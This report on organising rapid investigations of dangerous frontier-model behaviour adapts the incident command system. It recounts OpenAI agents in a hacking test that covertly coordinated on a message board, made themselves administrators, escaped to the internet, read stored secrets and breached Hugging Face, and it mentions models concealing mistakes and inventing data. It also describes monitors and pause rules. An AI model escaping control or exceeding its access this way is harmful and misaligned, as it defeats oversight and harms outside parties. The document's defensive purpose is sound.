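# Staffing Rapid Investigations of Dangerous Behaviour in Frontier AI Models

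## Surprising model behaviour and the incident command system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The companies that build these models test them before and after release, and occasionally a model does something dangerous that nobody at the company expected. Someone must then stop the behaviour, limit the damage and find out why it happened, usually at short notice and with people who already have other duties. American fire services have organised temporary teams of this kind since the 1970s under the incident command system (ICS), a standard way to organise an emergency response, with fixed roles and one chain of command. Hospitals, public health agencies and software companies later adapted it.

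An *anomalous evaluation result* is a test outcome that surprises the developer and may show dangerous capability or behaviour. In 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an isolated test environment. The models were running as agents (programs that carry out long tasks with software tools), and they began to communicate with one another through an internal server, something nobody had planned for.

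A *deployment incident* is harmful or unauthorised behaviour by a model in real use, inside or outside the company. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A company raises the number of requests that customers may send each hour, which makes automated agents practical for the first time. A network of these agents is then found stealing trade secrets about computer chips, with no clear sign of who instructed them.

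Odd test results and deployment incidents can overlap. OpenAI's test was a routine evaluation, but it ended with the models breaking into systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. The distinction matters mainly because it affects who knows most at the start. After an odd test result, that is the evaluation owner (the person or team that built or ran the test), while after a deployment incident it may be a customer or a journalist.

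### Containment, causes and conduct

Responders have three jobs that are easy to confuse, partly because all three use the same logs and transcripts. (A transcript records the messages, tool use and, where the developer kept it, reasoning from one model run.) Containment means stopping the behaviour and limiting its effects. Cause-finding means explaining why the model behaved as it did. Reviewing conduct means judging whether the company acted well, including whether staff overlooked warnings, whether the safeguards they had switched off should have stayed on, and whether they told outsiders soon enough.

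A team can contain an incident without knowing its cause, and the problem may then return. Google's *Incident Response* describes a 2017 bug that made the company's smart speakers fetch voice-recognition files 50 times more often than they should have. Developers relieved the resulting overload and let the software release continue because they believed they had found the cause, but they had found a different bug. The problem came back, and over a weekend in June half of users' requests failed. Google counts three times that the team stopped the harm, but only finding the real cause kept it from returning. An AI developer that shuts down a test run is in a similar position, because whatever training put into the model is still there and other copies may be running elsewhere.

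People who judge conduct need more distance from an incident than those who contain or explain it. The evaluation owner knows best how the test worked but is poorly placed to judge whether its isolation was good enough. People also speak less freely when someone might be blamed. In *Conceptual Framework for Understanding Incident Management Systems During Public Health Emergencies* (Clark-Ginsberg, Fisher and colleagues, 2022), public health responders said that colleagues hesitate to bring up weaknesses because they fear political fallout and damaged relationships. A company can use its own staff to contain and explain an incident, but it is less convincing as the judge of its own behaviour.

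### Why the team is temporary

No single department knows enough to investigate surprising model behaviour alone. The evaluation owner knows which safeguards were off and what a normal result looks like. Alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, can tell a strange tactic in a transcript from a familiar one. Security engineers can trace which machines the model reached, and the training staff know which behaviour the training rewarded. Infrastructure engineers know how to stop a job and which logs will be deleted overnight. Lawyers know whom the company must notify, and communications staff have to answer customers and the press.

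OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident covers a range of subjects, including the design of the test environment, a previously unknown software vulnerability, login credentials that other companies had left exposed, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developer did not intend.

A permanent team could do only part of this work. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up a dedicated team to design and maintain response procedures, modelled on a security operations centre, which typically works around the clock. Such a team can watch for trouble, keep the plan current and make the first decisions. But it can hardly keep an expert on every model and test in reserve, so the company still has to borrow people from other teams. These people may not know one another or share a vocabulary, and they have their own managers. California's fire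 agencies had similar problems in 1970.

### From the California fires to a national standard

Over 13 days that year, fires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* says that the agencies cooperated as well as they could, but that communication and coordination problems hampered them. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* gives a fuller list of the problems in those years. Too many people reported to one supervisor. Agencies used different structures and different words for the same things, their radios did not work together, and lines of authority were unclear. "Probably the worst problem" was that objectives were vague or missing. Hardly any of these problems are specific to fire, which helps explain why the incident command system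 spread so far beyond firefighting.

In 1971 Congress paid the Forest Service to design something better. State agencies and four local fire departments joined in 1972, and the programme became known as FIRESCOPE. Its designers required the system to suit incidents of any kind and size, to work for routine use as well as disasters, to be standard enough for people from different agencies and regions to merge quickly into one organisation, and to be cost-effective. The partners agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of the system on several wildfires in 1978. By 1981 the major fire agencies of Southern California used it widely, and increasingly for emergencies other than fires. Google gives 1968 as the year of origin, but FIRESCOPE's own chronology starts with the 1970 fires.

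In the White House's *Directive on Management of Domestic Incidents* (2003), President George W. Bush ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to create a National Incident Management System, with ICS among its core concepts. Federal agencies had to adopt the system and, from fiscal year 2005, make its adoption a condition of preparedness grants, as far as the law allowed. The secretary announced approval of the system on 1 March 2004, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fact Sheet* (2004). ICS therefore spread through American government partly because grants depended on it, so its popularity there is only weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

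### How the structure works

ICS divides the work into five functions, which the Forest Service considers necessary for incidents of any size. The right-hand column below gives each function's equivalent at an AI developer.

| Function | At a wildfire | In a model investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Sets objectives and priorities, approves the plan, authorises public statements | The same |
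| Operations | Directs the crews and aircraft that fight the fire | Stops runs, closes access, reads transcripts, tests explanations |
| Planning | Gathers information, tracks people, keeps records, prepares the written plan | Keeps the timeline and the list of open questions, drafts the plan, arranges handovers |
| Logistics | Provides supplies, facilities, radios, food and medical aid | Provides accounts, permissions, computing power, a secure workspace and meals |
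| Finance and administration | Records hours and costs, handles contracts and claims | Records hours and computing costs, hires outside specialists |

One person, the incident commander, is in charge of the response at any given time. Three officers may work directly for the commander: an information officer for the press and public, a liaison officer for other organisations, and a safety officer with the power to stop unsafe acts. An AI developer could likewise give someone the power to forbid a risky repeat of the test.

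*Unity of command* means that each person has one designated supervisor, which matters a good deal for borrowed staff. An infrastructure engineer on the response may talk to anyone, but she takes instructions only from that supervisor, and her everyday manager cannot quietly send her back to other work.

*Span of control* is the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics*, a course page from the US federal emergency agency, gives a guideline of one supervisor to five subordinates. Supervisors depart from this ratio when the work is very simple or very dangerous.

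*Modular growth* means the commander opens a position only when the work requires it and closes it afterwards. Until she delegates a function, she carries it out herself.

The incident command system also divides work into *operational periods*, fixed stretches of often 12 or 24 hours, each with its own written objectives. California EMSA's *Hospital Incident Command System Guidebook* (2014) sets out the planning cycle that hospitals follow. The team assesses the situation, fixes the length of the period, and sets safety priorities and objectives. It then chooses tactics, works out what people and equipment it needs, and issues assignments. Towards the end, it checks the results and plans the next period. The cycle produces an *incident action plan*, which records what the team is trying to achieve before the period ends and who is doing what. "Confirm by 18:00 that no copy of the agent still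 has network access" is a good objective for such a plan because the team can tell at 18:00 whether it has been met, whereas "Understand the model's behaviour" is too vague to check.

A hypothetical case shows how a response team grows. At nine in the morning, an evaluation owner notices that a model has acted outside its test environment. She is alone, so she is the commander and holds all five functions. She stops the run and calls for help.

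By ten there are four people. She is still in command, a security engineer leads operations with an infrastructure engineer under him, and the fourth person takes on planning, which at this stage mostly means writing everything down.

By early afternoon, four more people have joined operations and a communications officer has arrived, bringing the total to nine. The operations lead now has five direct reports. One more would exceed the guideline, so he splits his people into teams, each with a leader.

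By evening the investigation has twenty people. Five report to the commander: the heads of operations, planning and logistics, the communications officer, and a lawyer who acts as liaison officer. Operations has three teams, one for containment, one for transcripts and one for possible causes in training, each with a leader and three members. Two people work for the head of planning. Nobody has taken on finance, so the commander is still responsible for it. Twenty people can form 190 different pairs, and a group without a structure has to work out which of those pairs need to talk. This group has 19 reporting lines, and no supervisor has more than five direct reports.

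### Hospitals, health agencies and software firms

American hospitals adopted the incident command system in the late 1980s. They fill only the positions that an incident needs, and staff return to their normal work once their position closes. The emergency structure often differs from the hospital's everyday hierarchy, which California EMSA describes as a deliberate way to reduce confusion over roles and titles. At an AI developer that copied the practice, a research director might take instructions from a mid-level engineer for two days. The system's vocabulary has caused trouble, though. *Factors Affecting the Effectiveness of Hospital Incident Command System* (Bahrami, Ardalan and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which hospital staff did not know the system's language and could not use words such as "logistics" and "operations" to explain who led what.

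The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opened its first permanent emergency operations centre in 2003 and soon used it to respond to SARS. By the end of 2016 the agency had responded to 62 public health emergencies, according to *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions*, and on 244 other occasions it had used parts of its emergency programme without fully activating the centre. It also trained other governments. *CDC Support for Global Public Health Emergency Management* (Brencic, Pinto and colleagues, 2017) reports that Cameroon took eight weeks to activate its emergency centre for a cholera outbreak, one week for Lassa fever and 24 hours for avian influenza, all within 2016. Activation got much faster, but these were three different diseases, and Brencic, Pinto and colleagues work for the agency that gave the training.

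Software firms made the system smaller. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in the company's published guide to keeping its services running, describes four roles: command, operations, communication and planning. There is no finance role, and the planning lead handles the few remaining logistics tasks, such as ordering dinner. The commander keeps a record of the incident's current state in a document that several people can edit at once.

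During an incident at Google, only the operations team may change the system, a rule that ICS users at a fire would recognise. The chapter explains why with a fictional outage in which an engineer hears about the problem second-hand and makes a change without telling anyone, crashing the remaining servers. Google calls this freelancing. In a model investigation, a freelancer could do harm by rerunning a test or altering its environment before anyone has copied the records.

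During an outage at Google, the response team grew too large to work without structure. One Thursday morning, customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters. The engineer on call in London declared an incident at 7:06, with four people involved. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined the chat channel, and a handful of the first responders had been investigating separately without coordinating. The London engineer then gave command to a more experienced colleague in Seattle, who named leads for operations and communications. A call for more experts brought in a member of the security team, who noticed that a corrupted file was causing a component to fail. By 9:56 the team had a plausible cause. The outage ended after 6 hours and 40 minutes. By then 41 people had appeared in the channel, and the commanders had set up seven task forces, with up to four working at once.

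The person who spotted the fault was not on the original team, and nobody could have known at seven o'clock that she was the one to call. This supports using a structure that can absorb newcomers quickly. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because an outage visibly ends when the service works again, while a developer can stop a misbehaving model in minutes and still need weeks to explain what it did. OpenAI, for example, published its account of the July 2026 events in late August.

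### What kind of evidence exists

Most of what people know about ICS comes from case studies and after-action reviews, which are structured comparisons of what a response team planned with what happened. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) drew on nine disasters, a large number for this literature, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*. Controlled studies are few because fire chiefs won't fight real fires without a chain of command just to provide a comparison. Jensen and Waugh (2014) reviewed the state of knowledge in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System*.

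Reviews of the literature have the same weakness. Bahrami and colleagues started from 992 documents on hospitals, kept about fifty, and found more strengths than weaknesses described in them. But their quality checklist counted how many of the review's themes a publication touched on and ignored how well it had tested anything, so the findings reflect what authors have written about the system, not what anyone has measured. Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues started from the premise that nobody knows how effective public health agencies' incident management systems are, and used 254 relevant articles to draft a framework of what researchers would need to measure. They also separate the formal structure from the work people do inside it, such as sharing information and adjusting plans, which a company can still do badly after copying the structure.

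Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well incident management works. In *The Incident Management Measurement Tool (IMMT)*, Parks, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2025) tried out a staff survey and a guide for a visiting assessor in 23 incidents. They were testing whether the tool works, which has to be established before anyone can compare ways of running a response. Google reports that its approach cut the average time to recovery, but its chapter gives no figures.

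The record for AI is thinner still. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a developer should do once a released model turns out to be dangerous, and only a handful of documented cases have appeared since. The Hugging Face incident is among the best documented. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, and a contractor from Redwood Research conducted an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That inquiry concerned the agents. OpenAI's report covers the initial response in about three of its more than thirty pages.

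## Deciding when to convene a team

OpenAI's few pages on its response and the timeline at the end of its technical report are the fullest public record of an AI developer deciding whether to convene a team after an alert. The company received three alerts in the summer of 2026, and only the last led to a company-wide response.

When an alert signals that something may be wrong, somebody has to look at it, decide whether it needs more people than are already on duty, and if so declare an incident. Declaring an incident can be as simple as posting in a chat channel, but it means that a named person takes command, other people leave their normal work, and somebody starts keeping a record. Until then, whoever is on call is responsible for the alert.

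OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The public description omits the severity levels and the criteria for an incident.

Google's guide to managing incidents gives more specific criteria. Staff should declare an incident if they need a second team's help, if customers can see the problem, or if an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. Google prefers to declare early because a team can quickly close an incident that turns out to be trivial, but would struggle to organize a response that has already run for hours. The first criterion is probably the most useful for a model investigation, because customers rarely see what a model does in a test,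 and the problem may look solved within minutes if someone stops the run.

### From the first sighting to the July outage

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May, some had also used the server to reach the internet, despite OpenAI's attempts to block their access. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it did with this information, and its timeline shows no declared incident until July.

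On Saturday 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep inside the research environment. A port sweep is a systematic search for open services on a network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and saw that agents were using the package server to post messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain who received this advice or who had the authority to decide.

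The responders had traced the hacking traffic to a hacking test, which would be expected to produce it, so their advice was more reasonable than it looks now. They apparently did not know that agents had made themselves administrators of the server the evening before, and they could not have known that agents would break into an outside company two weeks later. But they did know that agents in a supposedly isolated test were communicating with one another and moving through the company's own network. Tracing this activity to a test explained where it came from but did not make it harmless. The obvious next step was to ask the evaluation owner whether the test was supposed to work that way. Under Google's rule, needing her help would have been reason enough to declare an incident.

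Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the server down. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken full control of the server. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

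OpenAI's July response was quick and fairly thorough for a server compromise. But OpenAI says the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to the leaders responsible", although responders had recognised the message board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in use in May. OpenAI's account of the response mentions security staff but no alignment researchers, who might have asked why agents on separate tasks were cooperating.

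Rebuilding the server wiped the message board but did not change the model behind most of the later activity, which had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet connection were available. Within a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again, and on 8 July they built a new board. According to Redwood Research, experiments that began that day launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

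This limits what a pause on 27 June could have achieved. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July and repaired the server, but the agents then got out through a different vulnerability. Stopping the run in June would probably have helped only if somebody had used the time to connect the May sighting, the port sweep and the training runs. Different people knew about each of these, which is a better argument for convening a team than anything the on-call staff could see on their screens. Whoever declares an incident can also search for earlier alerts about the same system and call the people who handled them, which takes little effort and would have helped here.

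OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its public statement the same day it wrote "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, describing several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. "Should" seems right for 27 June, because the responders already had enough information to call for help without needing to foresee what came next.

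Nearly everything known about who knew what comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026), so their inquiry did not cover any of the three alerts.

### The alert of 19 July

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had just launched tens of thousands of hacking agents, so in hindsight it might have made sense to search its network records for traffic to Hugging Face, but OpenAI does not report that anyone did.

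At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, 5:03 a.m. at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, the company's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, took control of a machine underneath the server and created a new administrator account. OpenAI does not say when its staff connected the alert to ExploitGym. They may have spent most of those hours looking for the source, or found it early and hesitated.

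All three alerts came on weekends, the second on the day after the Fourth of July. Three alerts are too few to show that thin weekend staffing played a part, and OpenAI does not suggest it did. Still, a developer that leaves tests running over a weekend needs people on duty who understand the tests and can stop them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reacted faster on Tuesday 28 July. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models, and its staff stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The institute had an advantage because it had read about OpenAI's incident a week earlier.

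On 19 July, nobody at OpenAI had reason to link the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies had probably been investigating the same incident separately.

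In its public disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the June alert, which became public with the technical report on 26 August.

The shutdown took longer than the disclosure. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down, and had locked away its weights, the files that contain the trained model. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down another version from the same family, which was little used and which staff had overlooked. A team needs someone who works on training early on, at least to list every copy of the model and where it is running.

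### What should count as a trigger

OpenAI is writing severity-based triggers that will set out which behaviours staff must escalate and the response at each level. Its three examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. Because these triggers describe behaviour, staff can act before there is any damage to measure. The May sighting and the June alert would both have met at least one of them, but a scale based on damage would have put both near the bottom.

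The examples also closely resemble the incident that prompted them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes further cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. In one, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. None of the three examples covers this case, because it crosses no security boundary and involves no coordination, but OpenAI presents the examples only as part of a longer list.

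In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. An event like this is hard to classify because it is not obviously a break-in or an outage, and a security engineer and an alignment researcher could each reasonably assume that the other would handle it.

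A list of triggers therefore needs a catch-all, such as "the model did something that nobody on duty can explain". It also matters who may use it. Under OpenAI's September procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and employees who think the company should disclose an incident can go to senior leadership if someone overrules them. That procedure governs publication, with deadlines of six or twelve business days for the simpler cases, so it is much too slow for assembling a team. The same openness would suit the decision to convene, though. If any employee can declare an incident and only the commander can close it, a junior engineer on a Sunday morning does not have to find a director first. (OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause, isolate and restart systems.)

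There are few existing criteria to copy for the most serious incidents. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, and proposed some.

### How wildfire agencies size a team

American wildfire agencies grade incidents from Type 5, the simplest, to Type 1, the most complex, and match the team to the grade. The commander works through a checklist, called a complexity analysis, that covers how the fire is behaving, what it threatens, how safe and how tired the crews are, and whether the present organisation can cope. Several bad answers are a reason to ask for a team qualified for the next, more complex type. The commander repeats the analysis as conditions change.

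The descriptions of fires below are rules of thumb, and the right-hand column is only a rough translation for an AI developer.

| Type | At a wildfire | In a model investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One or two crews or engines, up to about six people, for a few hours | The evaluation owner and an on-call engineer check a strange transcript |
| 4 | Several crews or engines, for no more than one operational period | Up to about ten people work for one shift, and the commander does most of the managing |
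| 3 | Work may last several periods, and the commander fills some of the senior positions | About twenty people from several departments work for some days |
| 2 | People come from outside the area, with most positions filled and a written plan for each period | Much of the company takes part, with outside specialists |
| 1 | National resources, every senior position filled, often more than 1,000 people | Several companies and governments respond together |

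A small incident can be more complex than a large one. A small fire beside a town may need a more experienced team than a much larger fire in empty country. OpenAI's incident on 27 June did little visible damage but was complex, because understanding it required people from security, evaluation, training and alignment. OpenAI gave it a Type 5 response when it arguably needed a Type 4 one. The "whole-of-company response" that OpenAI mounted after the July alert, with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, was closer to Type 2.

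AI incidents are harder to grade than fires. Fire commanders can usually see roughly how big a fire is, and agencies have thousands of past fires to calibrate their judgement, but a developer looking at an odd transcript often cannot tell how serious the incident is. It therefore makes sense to grade an unexplained incident one level higher than it looks and to downgrade it after the first few hours.

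### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

In August OpenAI adopted a rule for its most serious alerts, which it first set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors examine a model's internal activity, its actions and, where available, its reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

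The monitoring is compulsory when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). For the more capable Astra models, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want a run to continue. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the agents were moving through the network.

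Had the rule applied from 12:03 on 19 July, the teams would have had to pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But they might not have known what to pause, because the alert concerned accounts on a server and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is therefore building tools that find and halt evaluations by model, task or type of work. It also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors may give less warning of the next incident, because OpenAI had improved their ability to spot this particular behaviour for its retrospective reviews.

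An agent can also do a lot in 30 minutes. If the alert takes half an hour and the decision another half hour, a model can act for an hour after monitoring detects it. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights at 20:15 UTC and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. Giving people 30 minutes to decide cannot prevent something that takes 22 minutes, although their decision can stop what follows.

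Software companies usually have a pager system that tries a second person after a few minutes, and then a manager, but the system also needs a default action in case nobody answers. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it has paged do not respond within a short time, and it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a system for testing environments that already acts without waiting for a person. When it detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

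By November OpenAI had moved in the same direction. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures, says that work in the research environment now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It adds that research models stop producing output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A strict rule is easier to accept when pauses are fast and reversible, because a mistaken pause does less harm.

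### Flags that people dismiss

The usual objection to a strict rule is alarm fatigue. Hospital monitors sound so often for harmless reasons that nurses and doctors become slower to respond, and may silence an alarm that matters. AI monitors also produce false positives. OpenAI's guidance for customers whose agents it monitors, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag means someone should review the agent's actions and does not establish that anything went wrong.

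Anthropic has reported something similar in its own training. It trains models in thousands of practice tasks, called environments, and automated monitors flag those where a model might earn rewards by cheating or where the task is broken. A person then has to judge each flag. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, and flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have.

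In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. With that many faulty environments, a reviewer who dismisses flags without checking them will soon make serious mistakes. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working to make its monitors more accurate.

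Anthropic does not say how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed or why. Fatigue, vague criteria and pressure to keep training on schedule are all plausible explanations. Reviewing training tasks also differs from answering a page at night. Still, the finding exposes a gap in the 30-minute rule. Responders must pause if they cannot reach a verdict, but OpenAI's public description does not address wrong verdicts, even though a tired engineer can get back to sleep soonest by calling the alert false.

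A developer could respond by making alerts a little harder to dismiss, since loosening the rule would not fix this. For instance, it could require a written reason and a second person's agreement to dismiss the most serious alerts. Someone else could later recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts to measure how often responders are wrong and how often the monitors are. If most alerts turn out to be false, the developer should improve the monitors before people stop believing them.

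### An invented case: 19 runs out of 50

Suppose an evaluation owner at an AI company gives an unreleased model the same kind of task 50 times, with written instructions about what it must not do. The scoring program flags forbidden actions in 19 of the runs. It is late afternoon, and she has read only a few of the transcripts. The instructions may be ambiguous, or the program may be counting harmless actions as forbidden. But the model may also have learned to ignore limits that get in its way, and other copies of it may be running elsewhere in the company. She has to decide whether to convene a team tonight or wait until morning.

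A simple rule is to convene a team if the expected loss from waiting, *pL*, exceeds the cost of convening, *C*. Here *p* is the probability that the signal reflects dangerous behaviour that needs a response now, and *L* is the extra loss that delay would cause if it does.

She wants eight people for six hours, which costs $14,400 at $300 an hour each. Pausing the model's work leaves $50,000 of computing idle, so *C* is $64,400. If delay would cost $20 million when the problem is real, the threshold is 64,400 divided by 20,000,000, or 0.32%. She should convene the team if she thinks the chance of a real problem is more than about 1 in 310.

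The scoring program recorded forbidden actions in 19 of 50 runs (38%), but if the program is faulty, the true rate could be zero. The person deciding whether to convene a team must separately estimate *p*, the chance that mundane explanations such as this one are wrong. She doesn't need a precise figure, only a view on whether *p* is above or below the threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

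| Assumption | *C* | *L* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $64,400 | $20 million | 0.32% |
| Delay would cost only $1 million | $64,400 | $1 million | 6.4% |
| Delay would cost $200 million | $64,400 | $200 million | 0.03% |
| Twenty people work for 24 hours, with computing idle throughout | $344,000 | $20 million | 1.7% |
| The pause interrupts a large training run and costs $5 million | $5,014,400 | $20 million | 25% |

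*L* is the hardest number to estimate. It should include losses to others. Hugging Face suffered much of the harm from OpenAI's slow start, and a developer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. But *L* covers only the harm that a team could prevent by starting tonight. If the damage has already happened, or the team could do nothing before morning, *L* may be small even though the incident is serious.

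Pausing the model's work first may change whether it is worth calling in the team. Suppose that a pause costs $50,000 and by itself prevents $19.5 million of the $20 million loss. Pausing then makes sense at any probability above 0.26%. The eight people can save only the remaining $500,000 by working tonight, so calling them in makes sense only above 2.9%. Between those two probabilities, the best decision is to pause the work and not call anyone in overnight, provided that extending the pause until morning does not cost much more.

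Alarm fatigue raises the threshold. A company that convened a team every time *p* was exactly 0.32% would assemble about 310 teams for each real emergency. At one a week, that is six years of false alarms, and people would stop turning up long before then. Suppose each false alarm lowers by one percentage point the chance that they respond properly to the next real emergency. With $20 million at stake, this adds $200,000 to the cost of a false alarm and raises the threshold to about 1.3%. The one percentage point is a guess, but even a small fatigue effect can cost more than the wages and idle computing.

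The evaluation owner puts *p* at about 5%. That is high enough to justify convening a team in every row of the table except those where delay costs only $1 million or the pause costs $5 million. At that probability, eight people and a six-hour pause are worth their cost if delay would cost more than about $1.3 million. She thinks the loss could easily be larger than that, because other teams are already using the model and nobody can tell her what it has access to. She pauses her test, declares an incident and asks for seven more people.

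## Appointing a commander and settling who decides

The evaluation owner in the invented case is now the incident commander, because she declared the incident and nobody else has arrived. She should hand over the job soon, because the others will need her to explain the test and the scoring program, and she can't do that well while also organising seven people.

A developer can decide in advance who takes over by keeping a roster of trained commanders, with one always on call. If each serves one week in eight, it needs eight commanders, or sixteen if it also wants a deputy on call. Whoever notices the problem commands until the rostered person has joined, read the record and announced in the incident channel that he is in command, so that everyone knows whose instructions to follow.

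Seniority is a poor way to choose a commander for these investigations, because a vice-president of research was not promoted for handling emergencies and may never have run one. Ansell and Keller (2014) explain in *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* that at a fire, the senior officer on the scene takes command and may later pass it to someone with more experience and authority. That works because senior fire officers have usually fought a lot of fires.

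Regular practice is probably a better guide. *A retrospective observational study of medical incident command and decision-making* describes how an ambulance commander and a medical commander shared the medical response to the 2011 bombing in Oslo. The ambulance commander did this work every day and knew his counterparts in the police and fire services from traffic accidents and building fires. For the physician who acted as medical commander, it was a secondary role that seldom came up. Both were unsure of their roles at first, and the ambulance commander had to negotiate decisions with a colleague he was not used to working with. This is a single event, but it suggests that a developer's commanders should keep in practice by managing the response to ordinary outages and other small incidents.

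### Why the commander should leave the analysis to someone else

A commander has to notice what nobody is working on, move people between tasks and make decisions before the facts are known. Someone absorbed in reading a transcript will not do these things.

Investigators also become attached to their explanations. If the commander believes the scoring program is faulty, people who report to him may hesitate to disagree, and he may assign most of them to work that could only confirm his belief. A separate cause lead can be wrong too, but then the commander is free to ask somebody else to check.

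The CDC built such a check into its response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. It set up a "Team B" of outside experts who discussed major decisions with the agency by conference call. Its chairman, David Sencer, had led the CDC during the 1976 swine flu scare and knew the danger of settling on an interpretation too early. Ansell and Keller describe only one call, about a vaccine shortage, in which the experts agreed with the agency, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made. But a developer could copy the idea with little effort, for example by asking two researchers outside the investigation to spend an hour looking for flaws in the leading explanation.

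The commander still has to understand what the experts tell him. The CDC wanted experts to report to experts. Its incident manager in 2009, Stephen Redd, was a physician and former outbreak investigator who ran the agency's influenza coordination unit, and his deputy was also a physician. A commander at an AI developer should be able to follow an argument about reward hacking without having the basics explained, but he doesn't need to be able to resolve it.

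### Who may decide what

The table below is a proposal for who makes which decisions at a developer. In a small response, one person can hold several of these roles, but the commander should not also be the cause lead.

| Role | Main task | May decide alone | Must ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Sets objectives, assigns people, settles disputes | Pausing any run, isolating any model, calling in any employee, warning an organisation at risk | Executives, before restarting the model or making a public statement |
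| Containment lead | Stops the behaviour and limits its effects | Stopping runs, revoking credentials, disconnecting machines | Commander, before wiping a machine or shutting down a service that customers use |
| Cause lead | Explains why the model behaved as it did | Which explanations to test, and who reads which transcripts | Commander and safety officer, before running the model again |
| Planning and records lead | Keeps the timeline, the plan and the list of open questions | Ordering anyone to preserve records, setting times for reports | Commander, before changing an objective |
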